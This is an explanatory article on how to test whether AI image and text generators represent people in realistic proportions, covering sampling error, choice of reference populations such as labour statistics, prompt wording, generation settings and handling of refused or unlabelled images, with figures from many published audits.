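# Testing whether AI image and text generators represent people as they are

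## What it means for a generator to match a population

An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's GPT Image models. Chatbots similarly produce stories and other prose from prompts. Prompts are usually short and leave most of the result open. Someone who asks for "a doctor" hasn't specified a sex, age or race, but the picture will show a person with a particular appearance. To test whether a generator represents people as they are, researchers run prompts like this many times, count the kinds of people in the results, and compare the counts with a real population.

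Researchers call a prompt that leaves a trait open *underspecified*. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, took the term from linguistics and applied it to image generators. They pointed out that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture has to show. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" does not specify which foods count as breakfast or which animals as pets, and both depend on the culture. Writers also omit what readers take for granted, such as that people in pictures normally wear clothes. Hutchinson and colleagues called these details "unmarked defaults". A longer prompt specifies more but never everything, and an image generator has to fill in the rest. As Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) observed in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes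 at Large Scale*, an image of a doctor has to give the doctor a skin tone even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Hutchinson and colleagues warned that the filled-in details could repeat social stereotypes and proposed, among other things, that generators return a varied set of images instead of a single one.

### Why one image proves little

A generator draws each output at random from probabilities it learned in training. In a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the randomness enters at the start. As Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues explain in *Stable Bias*, developers train the model to reverse the gradual addition of noise to an image. It can then begin with pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, and often a different person. A text generator makes a long series of smaller draws, one for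 each word or piece of a word.

The *output distribution* is the share of each kind of output when the same prompt runs many times. Suppose a generator shows a woman in exactly half of its pictures of doctors. A single picture will show a man half the time, and four pictures in a row will all show men once in every 16 tries on average. Four pictures of male doctors are therefore very weak evidence of bias, though a hundred in a row would be strong evidence. With 100 images and a true share near 50%, the observed share will fall within about 9.8 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) gives this margin for its counts of men and women in 20 occupations.

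A generator's *default depiction* is the kind of person it shows most often for an underspecified prompt. Defaults differ between systems. When Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, collected 50 images for the prompt "person", 70% of those from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed men, while 66% of those from Stable Diffusion showed women. At least 70% of the people in both sets were white. A default can also hold across many prompts. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of generated scenes, Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations named without a gender. Women are the majority of American workers in seven of those 11.

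A generator's default can misrepresent a population even when it is realistic. Suppose 60% of the workers in a profession are men. In 100 images, a generator that follows the real shares shows about 60 men and 40 women, while one that always gives the most likely case shows 100 men. Each of those 100 images is realistic, since most people in the profession are men, but the set overstates the share of men by 40 percentage points. Inspecting the images one at a time would not reveal this error.

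Checking single images would in fact favour the wrong generator. Treat each image as a guess at the sex of a worker picked at random from the profession. The generator that shows only men guesses right 60% of the time. The one that follows the real shares is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A developer who rewards the best guess for each picture therefore pushes the system towards the all-male set. (Why real models lean towards the likeliest case is a longer story, in which both the training data and the settings at generation play a part; *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) follows the settings, using Stable Diffusion's images of lawyers.)

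A slight majority of American flight attendants are women, but when Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 faces of flight attendants with Stable Diffusion, their method classed all 100 as female. They call this *amplification*, here meaning a larger skew in the images than in the world.

A generator can amplify imbalances in a population even when its output correlates strongly with the population's figures. Naik and Nushi compared the share of women in generated images of each occupation with the share in US labour statistics, and found correlations of 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Yet DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the labour figure for only eight of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion for seven. Both systems had roughly learned which jobs employ a higher share of women, but they got the proportions badly wrong. The claim that a generator "reflects" the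 labour market may refer to either the ranking of occupations or the proportions. Here, matching a population means getting the proportions right.

### Who appears, how they look, and how much they vary

A set of images can be wrong in ways other than its proportions of men and women, and it helps to separate three questions.

A tester can measure who appears, and how often, by counting. In the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used, women hold 48% of jobs in the sciences. In their images of scientists from four versions of Stable Diffusion, between 1% and 18% were women, depending on the version. The *representation gap* is the difference between the output distribution and the *reference distribution*, which is the set of shares that the tester compares it with. The tester has to justify the choice of reference distribution separately.

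Who appears and how they are portrayed are separate questions, because a prompt can fix the first and leave the second open. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 generators prompts that named a group, a sex and an occupation but never mentioned looks. They asked 550 American adults to rate a sample of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and each of the 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Automated scoring also gave the highest average scores to faces from prompts for white people and the lowest to faces from prompts for Nigerians. Some of that gap could come from the scoring programs. But on one of them the difference between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard units among generated images and only 0.23 among photographs,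 so the program's bias cannot account for all of it. A tester who only counted groups would have missed these differences, since the prompts had fixed the groups in advance. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, made the same distinction for Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, reporting the skew in gender and race separately from subtler biases in facial expression and appearance.

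Matching a population also depends on how much the outputs vary. A set of 100 scientists could contain exactly 48 women and still show the same woman 48 times. In a milder case, Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 returned a rather uniform set of images for the prompt "female announcer", mostly of women of East Asian appearance. Luccioni and colleagues built a simple tool for spotting uniformity, which aligns and averages all the faces generated for a profession. The average is sharper when the faces are more alike.

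A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Bianchi and colleagues reported that DALL-E 2, which had OpenAI's measures against stereotyping, produced a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features when the prompt named an occupation. But when they asked it for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed a woman who seemed to be listening while someone else led. When they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it showed the woman leading.

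DALL-E 2 may not have done well on who appears in its images, though. Bianchi and colleagues presented striking examples from the first page of results. The two teams that counted DALL-E 2's occupation images in bulk (Naik and Nushi, and Luccioni and colleagues) found severe skews, in several respects worse than Stable Diffusion's. The studies may disagree because a page of results is too small a sample, or because the system changed between them. Luccioni and colleagues note that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, or even whether they were reaching the same model on different days.

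### The audits of 2022 and 2023

Most of what the public first heard about skewed image generators came from four investigations of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In November 2022, Bianchi and colleagues released a study of ten occupations, with 100 Stable Diffusion faces for each. Their method classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States were white. In June 2023, Bloomberg published *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, for which its reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 images for each of 14 jobs. About 3% of the generated judges were women, compared with 34% of American judges.

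In August 2023, Naik and Nushi, both at Microsoft, reported that for 72% of the occupations they examined, DALL-E 2 produced no Black workers in 50 images. Luccioni and colleagues ran the broadest study, covering 146 professions and three systems (DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion), and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference the same year. They used a program to caption the images and examined the captions that mentioned a gender. For DALL-E 2, about 20% of those captions mentioned a woman, while women made up 47% of the workers in the same professions.

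The agreement among the four teams is more persuasive than any one of their figures, because they labelled their images in different ways and an error in one method would not explain the results of the others. Bianchi and colleagues used the component of Stable Diffusion that links pictures with words to measure how close each image was to averaged photographs of each group. Bloomberg's reporters judged gender by eye. Naik and Nushi paid three online workers to label each image and took the majority answer. However, all four teams compared their images with American figures. Dina Bass, one of Bloomberg's authors, conceded to Marketplace, in *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), that this was "not a perfect comparison" for a system whose training images come from all over the world. The agreement also had exceptions, since Naik and Nushi's Stable Diffusion images showed more women among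 pilots and police officers than the labour statistics do.

These systems are no longer current. OpenAI shut off developers' access to DALL-E 2 in May 2026, on the date set in its *Deprecation Reminder*. It released its current image models, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, on 4 November 2026 (OpenAI, *Changelog*). Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion 3.5 by late 2024 (Campus Technology, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Text-to-Image Generation Model*, 2024).

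Newer systems still don't match the population. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), a fast variant of Stable Diffusion 3.5 was consistently further from US Census shares than the other tested models, and Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% in its occupation images. Every model in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) produced too many faces under 40 when the prompt gave no age.

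Whether image generators are improving depends partly on the benchmark. Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium. The newest was no closer than the oldest to an even split of men and women, with the average occupation 29.1 points away from 50%, compared with 28.9 for the oldest. It was closer to the labour statistics, under-representing women by an average of 20 points, compared with 27 for the oldest. SDXL, the third of the four, did worst on both measures. The paper's title fits the even-split results better than the labour-statistics results.

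Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. The latest OpenAI model that Alvero and colleagues tested was GPT Image 2, which OpenAI has already scheduled to shut down in February 2027. The company promises developers only three months' notice before it retires an image model. Testers therefore need a procedure they can repeat on later models.

### The steps of a test

The steps below apply in the same order to images and text, but tests of text look at characters or survey answers instead of faces. The first four steps use Gupta and Brown's study as the example.

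1. **Choose the comparison.** The tester settles on a reference distribution before generating anything, since it is tempting afterwards to pick the yardstick that gives the nicer result. Gupta and Brown took US labour statistics for 20 occupations.
2. **Write the prompts and draw the sample.** They used five neutral wordings for each occupation, such as "a headshot of a" followed by the job, and generated 20 images per wording from each model.
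3. **Label the outputs.** A depicted person has no identity of their own, so the label records a *perceived attribute*: the sex, age, race or skin tone that a viewer, or a program called a classifier, assigns to the figure. Gupta and Brown used a classifier named DeepFace. One of them then checked 50 images by eye and agreed with it on 48.
4. **Measure the gap.** They subtracted the labour figure from the share of women in the images and set the result against the margin of error. A fuller test also looks at combinations of traits, at portrayal and at variety.
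5. **Look for the cause.** A gap may come from the training data, from later tuning, from the settings at generation, or from a step in which the service rewrites the user's prompt.
6. **Correct the outputs and test again.** The second test keeps the prompts, the labelling and the comparison of the first. If any of them changed as well, nobody could say whether the correction had worked.

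## Choosing the population to compare with

Suppose a tester runs the prompt "a surgeon" 100 times and gets 90 pictures of men and 10 of women. The tester needs a reference distribution to judge whether that is too few women, too many or about right, and several distributions are reasonable.

Auditors of image generators often use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys households and publishes the share of women in each occupation every year. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counts the country's doctors by specialty. For Britain, the Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Just 6% of surgeons working in private healthcare are women* (2026) gives separate figures for the National Health Service (NHS) and for private hospitals. The table shows how the same 100 images score against each of these sources and against an even split between women and men.

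| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap in the images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −40 points | Far too few women |
| US surgeons, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 25.9% | −15.9 points | Too few women |
| NHS consultant surgeons (RCS England) | 16.9% | −6.9 points | Perhaps too few |
| Japanese hospital surgeons, 2024 (Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare) | 9.7% | +0.3 points | A match |
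| Surgeons in the UK's five largest private hospital groups (RCS England) | 6.2% | +3.8 points | Perhaps too many |

The two British verdicts are qualified with "perhaps" because 100 images is a small sample. Finding ten women in 100 images is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%, a range that includes both British figures but is well short of the American figure and the even split.

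The reference figures are uncertain too. Data USA, a website that compiles government statistics, puts women at 20.1% of American surgeons in 2024, which would shrink the American gap from 16 points to 10. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its 2025 averages aren't strictly comparable with other years because they leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. Japan's 9.7% covers only hospital doctors whose main field is plain "surgery". Including doctors at clinics and the specialties that the ministry groups with surgery raises it to about 13%, which the images still match within sampling error.

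### The candidates

A company that sells one generator everywhere might compare its output with the world's population, because its users come from many countries and no single country is the obvious standard. But there is no worldwide count of surgeons or bakers in comparable categories. A world average also mostly reflects the most populous countries, and few users would recognise it as the population around them.

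A national or local census is easier to get and closer to what a particular user sees. It suits prompts such as "a person" or "a neighbour", and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* used US Census shares in this way. However, the tester has to decide which country the user is in, and the prompt rarely indicates this. A census also counts everyone, so it is the wrong comparison for a job that only some kinds of people get to do. Narrower populations fit such prompts best, such as surgeons for "a surgeon" or malaria patients for "a patient with malaria". But the figures for these populations reflect past exclusion. If hospitals once refused to train women, a generator that matches today's surgeons reproduces part of the resulting imbalance.

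Generated images can also be compared with existing pictures. A magazine that replaces stock photographs with generated images may mainly want to know whether its readers will see a different set of people from before, and a comparison with photographs or search results shows this directly. For some aspects of portrayal, there are few alternatives. No census records how attractive people are, which is why Alvero and colleagues compared their generated faces with photographs. But photo collections have their own skews, and a generator that matches them will have the same ones.

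Comparing outputs with the training images can show whether a generator copied a skew or enlarged it, which helps in finding the cause, but it can't show whether the outputs represent any population fairly. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) borrows a useful distinction from earlier work on truthful AI. Output is *truthful* if it fits the facts about the world, and *honest* if it faithfully reflects what the system learned in training. A generator trained on a skewed collection of photographs could therefore be honest without being truthful.

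Equal shares require no population statistics, so a tester can apply them to prompts for which none exist, such as "a kind person". Richter and colleagues found several audits that use equal shares. One, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, treats 50% as unbiased for each gender and 10% for each of ten skin tones. The standard is clear with two categories, but with more it depends on how the tester draws them. An even split over the six racial and ethnic categories commonly used in American medical research would give each about 17%, so a fair set would contain as many Pacific Islanders as Asians.

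Finally, a developer might deliberately over-represent a group that a profession has excluded. The argument for this, which Richter and colleagues trace to work by Friedrich and colleagues, is that showing more of a group for a limited time, for example in advertisements, can draw attention to discrimination against it. But a tester can't measure how far a generator is from this goal until someone states a number, since showing more women surgeons than there are could mean 30 in 100 or 80 in 100.

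### When the prompt and the official category don't match

Occupation prompts can be hard to match to official figures, because people write prompts in everyday words and statistical offices use their own categories. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown combined two categories from American figures, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%), into a reference of 46%. The four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested showed women in 8% to 20% of the cleaner images. That is a shortfall of 9 to 21 percentage points if the reference is janitors and building cleaners, and 69 to 81 points if it is maids and housekeepers.

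The generator shows too few women even against the reference most favorable to it, but the size of the gap is close to arbitrary because it depends on which reference is chosen. It also depends on the year of the data. In the 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women are 36.2% of janitors and 86.4% of housekeepers, or about 55% of the two groups combined. "Cleaner" has gone from a job with slightly more men to one with slightly more women, while the pictures have stayed the same.

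"Scientist" covers even more occupations. Gupta and Brown matched it to the bureau's broad group for the life, physical and social sciences, which gave them a figure of 48% women. They say that average combines physicists, about 20% of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75% of whom are. If the generator has in effect learned that a scientist is someone with a flask, chemists would be a fairer comparison. Women were 31.1% of chemists and materials scientists in 2025. The broad group also includes many people who are not usually called scientists, since roughly 30% of it were technicians by the bureau's 2025 counts. The images had at most 18% women, which is below all of these figures except perhaps the one for physicists.

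The share of women among surgeons also varies by specialty and country. Women were 7.0% of American orthopaedic surgeons in 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). In the NHS in 2024, they ranged from 8.8% of consultants in trauma and orthopaedics to 28.9% in paediatric surgery (RCS England). In Japanese hospitals, more than half of breast surgeons are women. A picture of someone in scrubs seldom shows what kind of surgeon the person is, so it is often unclear which figure to compare it with.

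The mapping can also go wrong when an auditor shortens the official job titles into prompts. One such table on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, shortens "First-line supervisors of retail sales workers" to "supervisor". Women were 47% of the retail supervisors in that table. But the prompt "supervisor" also covers supervisors of firefighters, 1.3% of whom were women in the 2025 figures, and supervisors of office staff, 68.6% of whom were women. "CEO" is also ambiguous. About 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies are women, as Richter and colleagues note, but women make up 33.0% of the bureau's category of chief executives, which includes those of far smaller organisations. If 20 of 100 generated images of CEOs show women, women are over-represented compared with the Fortune 500 and under-represented compared with the bureau's category.

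The official tables also present two problems. First, figures for small occupations can swing widely from year to year. Gupta and Brown used the 2023 averages, which put women at 34% of judges, but the 2025 table puts them at 50.5%. Judges don't leave office nearly fast enough to explain that jump, so it is probably mostly survey noise in an occupation of only 57,000 people. Second, the racial categories overlap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, and its table lists housekeepers as 74.7% white and 49.8% Hispanic. An auditor who gives each face exactly one label from a list that includes both "white" and "Hispanic" can't compare the results with those columns, because the columns count some people twice.

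Testers can guard against most of this with fairly little work by scoring the images against every category that the prompt might plausibly mean and reporting the smallest gap along with the gap for their preferred category. If the smallest gap is still larger than the sampling error, the finding doesn't depend on which category they preferred.

### Prompts with a factual answer

For some prompts, the facts determine who should appear. Every member of the US Senate in 1850 was a white man, so pictures that vary the race or sex of senators from that year are wrong. Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake in 2024, when it varied the ethnicity of German soldiers from the Second World War. For "a surgeon", the test is whether the proportions across many pictures match those among real surgeons. No such comparison is possible for "a hero", because heroes are not a defined population.

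A prompt can determine one trait of the person shown and leave another open. For example, a patient with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, has to be female but could be of any race. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether image generators get such traits right. The study used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with" followed by one of 29 diseases, and made 80 images per disease with each of four generators: Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. Adobe refused the prompts for two diseases and Bing stopped partway through another, which left 9,060 images. Twelve medical researchers labelled the patients' apparent age, sex, race and weight.

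The reference was epidemiology, meaning the recorded make-up of the people who have each disease, mostly worldwide. Wiegand and colleagues graded each trait as accurate, imprecise or wrong. For sex they compared the ratio of women to men in the images with the real ratio, and allowed a difference of up to a factor of 1.5 for "accurate" and 3 for "imprecise". For race they added up the differences between the two sets of percentages. Pyloric stenosis, a stomach blockage in infants, shows how that works:

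| Group | Real patients | Adobe's images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 39% | 8% | 31 |
| White | 36% | 79% | 43 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| Black | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences sum to 86. Sums under 50 counted as accurate and sums over 100 as wrong, so this set was rated "imprecise". That rating seems generous, since the set's share of white patients was more than twice the real one.

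Even on this lenient scale, only two of the 114 combinations of disease and generator were accurate on age, sex and race together, both from Meta. Wiegand and colleagues had chosen 14 of the diseases because they affect a particular age, sex or racial group. Midjourney showed the right group for nine of these diseases, and Adobe for two. Adobe and Meta showed both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia.

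Pooling the diseases would have hidden those errors. Across all of Adobe's images, 49% of the patients were men, close to the 52% among real patients. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that the companies had adjusted their systems to balance the sexes without accounting for the disease. They couldn't check this from outside, but it would explain how a generator can nearly match the real average and still show women with prostate cancer.

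Race was inaccurate even in the pooled figures. White people made up 87% of Adobe's patients, 78% of Midjourney's, 68% of Bing's and 28% of Meta's, compared with 20% of real patients worldwide. This ranking depends heavily on the worldwide reference. Meta came closest to it, but Meta's images would be the least accurate of the four for a medical school in a mostly white country that wanted pictures of its own patients. The weight comparison is even weaker. Between 88% and 96% of the generated patients appeared to be of normal weight. Wiegand and colleagues compared this with 63%, but that figure describes the general population, not people with these diseases, and weight is hard to judge from a face.

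Disease names can also be hard to match to population data. The only usable figures for cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, covered gallbladder and biliary diseases in general. "Anxiety disorder" includes phobias, which typically begin around age 8, and generalised anxiety, which typically begins around 32, so the right age for the patient depends on which disorder is meant. The images date from 2024, and the generators have changed since.

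### What users say they want

Most audits choose their reference without asking the people who use the images, but Richter and colleagues surveyed 719 people in the United States, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. The survey began with 15 questions of the form "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six concerned the categories in the study: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergartner (which participants evidently took to mean a kindergarten teacher), thief and terrorist. The other nine, on topics such as depression, were decoys to hide the study's purpose.

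Each participant then saw eleven AI-generated images for one of the six categories. Every image showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten. The participant picked the image whose mix they thought was most appropriate.

On average, people chose something close to what they believed to be true. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average choice did not differ significantly from the average belief. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the average choice was somewhat closer to an even split than the average belief. The difference was largest for CEOs. Participants believed that 80% of CEOs were men and preferred images in which about 66% were. Women and men answered alike, and so did people with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes.

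The individual answers are messier than the averages. Richter and colleagues sorted them as follows:

- 26% chose exactly the proportion they had said was real.
- 5% chose an even split.
- 12% chose a majority of the sex that is in the minority in reality.
- 14% believed the category was mixed but chose ten people of the dominant sex.

Most of the rest chose an image that differed from their stated belief by one person out of ten. They had answered 15 such questions beforehand, so some had probably forgotten what they said. In total, nearly 60% of participants chose an image within one person of their belief. So there is a preference for perceived reality, though it is far from unanimous. The 14% seem to have wanted a typical example of the category, which is roughly what a generator with a strong default depiction already gives them.

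However, participants' beliefs were often wrong. They thought women made up 18% of firefighters, 76% of nurses and 79% of kindergarten teachers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 are 5.1% for firefighters, 87.3% for registered nurses and 97.1% for preschool and kindergarten teachers. In all three cases, participants thought the workforce was more evenly split between men and women than it is. People may want the true proportions but be mistaken about them, or they may want pictures that look right to them. A generator can't satisfy both preferences, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them because nobody told the participants the real figures before they chose.

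The study also covered only gender and only Americans. It showed people ten figures at a time, but someone who needs one picture of a firefighter never sees a proportion.

### Accuracy or equal shares

Richter and colleagues say that even a common preference doesn't show which standard is right. A majority can prefer a stereotype. The researchers ask developers who depart from what users expect to say so openly and explain why.

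The best argument for accuracy is that pictures inform people. Someone who has never met a surgeon may form an idea of surgeons partly from images, and a set with the wrong proportions misinforms them, whichever group it overrepresents. How much generated images change viewers' beliefs is an empirical question. Accuracy also applies the same rule to every case. Under that rule, images of eclampsia patients show only women, and about a quarter of the American surgeons shown are women. A rule of equal shares needs an exception whenever the facts exclude a group.

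Defenders of equal shares answer that today's proportions partly result from unfair treatment, and that a picture of a surgeon isn't a statistical claim. They can add that the proportions are changing. In Japan, women are 9.9% of practising doctors aged 70 or over and 36.8% of those under 30, so a picture that matches the whole profession is already out of date for people entering it. But this only supports comparing with young doctors instead of all doctors, and most young Japanese doctors are still men. Justifying a 50% share requires the moral claim that each sex is owed equal visibility whatever the figures are, which labour surveys can't confirm or refute.

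The right standard therefore depends largely on what the images are for. Images in a textbook chapter on who works in surgery should match the actual workforce, but a poster inviting schoolchildren to consider surgery mostly doesn't need to. People can use the same two-word prompt for both, so the developer of a general-purpose generator can't pick the right standard for each user, and it's better for an auditor to report results against at least two. Often the result is the same under either standard. Women were 49.4% of the American science workforce in 2025, so a generator that shows 18% women falls well short of both the workforce share and an even split. The two standards differ most for the jobs most segregated by sex. A generator that exactly matched the share of women among American firefighters would miss an even split by 45 percentage points.

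## Writing prompts and drawing a sample

After choosing a reference distribution, a tester has to decide what to type, how to access the generator and how many images to make. These decisions can change the result more than the choice of generator.

### Wording and language

It is easy to leave "he" and "female" out of an underspecified prompt, but harder to avoid less obvious cues. A surname, a place name, or even a word that seems unrelated to sex can suggest who should appear.

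Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated portraits of five hospital professions with six image models that anyone can download. They ran each prompt with no extra word and then with "corporate", "beautiful", "aesthetic" or "neutral" before "portrait", making 100 images each time. Among the surgeons FLUX.1-dev generated, 17% were men with no extra word, 67% with "corporate" and 5% with "beautiful". Qwen-Image generated only male surgeons whatever the word, so a word that doesn't change the share of men in one model may change it in another.

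Near-synonyms can differ just as much. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) ran four neutral prompts, each followed by "photorealistic", 400 times on each of two commercial generators. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
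| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

A tester who tried only "a human being" would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 shows almost only men, while one who tried only "someone" would conclude that it favours women. The average of the four, 70.6%, isn't close to most of the individual results. Testers therefore use several templates, which are sentences with a slot for the occupation, and should report the share for each alongside the average. The templates should also resemble what people type.

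Translating a prompt adds another choice. English "a doctor" has no exact equivalent in German, which has a masculine word, "Doktor", and a feminine one, "Doktorin". Speakers often use the masculine when they don't know the doctor's sex. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested five models with prompts for 150 occupations in nine languages. Each occupation had a direct prompt and an indirect one, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant. Indirect prompts brought the results closer to an even split between men and women on average, but large skews remained. The skews varied between languages with no clear link to grammar, and they also appeared in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender. Results in English therefore don't show what German or Korean users see.

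### One person or several

When Vandewiele and colleagues tried the prompt "a surgeon", they often got a whole surgical team. They switched to "a portrait of a surgeon", which reliably gave one person. This makes counting easy, but it tests portraits, which may not be what the user had in mind.

Prompts for groups can give quite different results from prompts for individuals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported that men were 79% of the people in images from individual prompts, such as "a doctor", and 56% in images from group prompts, such as three construction workers. The generator produces everyone in a picture together, so 100 pictures of three people count as 100 draws, not 300.

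Asking for two people in one image can also reveal a stereotype that doesn't show in single portraits. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) had OpenAI's DALL-E 3 draw people in stereotypically male occupations, first alone and then next to someone in a stereotypically female one. Their scores work out to about 35% men in the male-stereotyped occupations when drawn alone and 75% when drawn in pairs. They made only three single images per occupation, but the difference across the occupations is large. A tester who cares about advertisements or film scenes should test pairs separately and keep the results apart from those for single portraits.

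### Model, settings and seeds

A tester can run a downloadable model on their own computer and control every setting. A commercial service may add steps that the tester can't see, such as rewriting the prompt, and may change them without notice. Vandewiele and colleagues excluded such services for that reason. But testing the bare model may reveal little about what app users get.

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found two of these hidden influences. For "a surgeon", 82% of DALL-E 3's images showed women, compared with 2% for the downloadable SDXL. The data returned with DALL-E 3's images showed that OpenAI's service had rewritten the prompts, adding details such as sex and ethnicity, even when they asked it not to change anything. They also tested Meta's generator, Emu, through WhatsApp. With a Pakistani phone number, 86%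 of the images of "a politician" contained a Pakistani flag, while with a Ghanaian number the flags were Ghanaian. They had reset the phones beforehand, so the country code alone was probably enough to change the flags. Someone testing an app should therefore note the account's country and start a new chat for every image.

Newer services make it harder to know what counts as one draw. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the thinking mode can search the web, develop a basic prompt into a fuller plan and make several images from one request. Images from the same request may share a plan, so 25 requests for four images each provide weaker evidence than 100 requests for one image each.

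Default settings are the natural starting point because most users never change them, but downloadable models have no common default. One setting, guidance, controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Vandewiele and colleagues used guidance values from 1.0 to 8.0 across their six models and published the full list so that others could repeat the test.

The random seed is a number that determines the starting noise. Using a new seed for every image gives the best estimate of a generator's output distribution. Reusing seeds is better for comparing two prompts, because then only the wording differs. Friedrich and colleagues used the same seed for "doctor" and "Doktor" and got two pictures that were nearly identical except for the apparent gender. But a study that reuses 20 seeds throughout has only 20 starting points, however many images it makes.

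Finally, the tester should record the exact prompt, any rewritten version, the model's full name and the date. Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026. Without such records, conflicting results are hard to explain. Hammad and Sowah found that 82% of DALL-E 3's doctors and surgeons were women, whereas an earlier study found 29.7% among its medical professionals. They suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies, but the different prompts could also explain the gap.

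### Refusals and missing faces

Some prompts produce images that a tester can't label. The model Stable Cascade produced only buildings for "an architect", so Hammad and Sowah dropped that combination of model and prompt. Most of the astronauts from their four generators wore helmets that hid their faces, which left 93 usable images out of 200.

Dropping unusable images is safe only if they show the same mix of people as the rest, which is often doubtful. If a generator tends to show male firefighters in breathing masks and female firefighters in portraits, dropping images with hidden faces removes mostly men.

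A simple check is to count the images with hidden faces first as all women, then as all men. Suppose 60 of 100 images show men, 20 show women and 20 hide the face. Dropping the last 20 gives 75% men, counting them as women gives 60%, and counting them as men gives 80%. If the finding holds at both 60% and 80%, the hidden faces don't affect it. For the astronauts, the range would be more than 50 points wide, so the tester can conclude little from the visible faces. Pictures of buildings contain no person, so the tester should report them separately.

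Generating replacements until there are 100 faces has the same weakness as dropping images, but the weakness is less visible. Friedrich and colleagues addressed this by reporting how many attempts they needed. For the model MultiFusion, the median was 109 for direct prompts and 122 for indirect ones. In languages that a model hadn't been trained on, it sometimes took thousands of attempts. Vandewiele and colleagues replaced 68 of 15,000 images because they showed no people or both a man and a woman, which was too few to affect the overall results.

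The share of images without a label can also differ between the conditions being compared. In *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of grammatical gender, about 5.1% of the images from German, Russian and Italian prompts fitted neither "man" nor "woman", compared with 0.4% from English prompts. For Italian alone, the figure was 8.9%. Leaving those images out would remove far more of the Italian sample than of the English one.

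Commercial services block some images before the tester sees them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks on the request, on any uploaded image and on the finished picture, any of which can block the result. If the last check blocked pictures of women more often than pictures of men, the images that got through would show too few women. Testers should count refusals for each prompt and report them. In the tests for OpenAI's 2025 addendum, some requests to DALL-E 3 never produced an image. The company scaled the remaining shares to add up to 100%, which assumes that the missing images would have looked like the others.

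### How many images

For a share *p* in a sample of *n* independent images, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 images and a share of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or 9.8 percentage points.

| Images | Margin at 50% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Twenty images are enough to show that a generator strongly favours men, but too few to distinguish 50% men from 65%.

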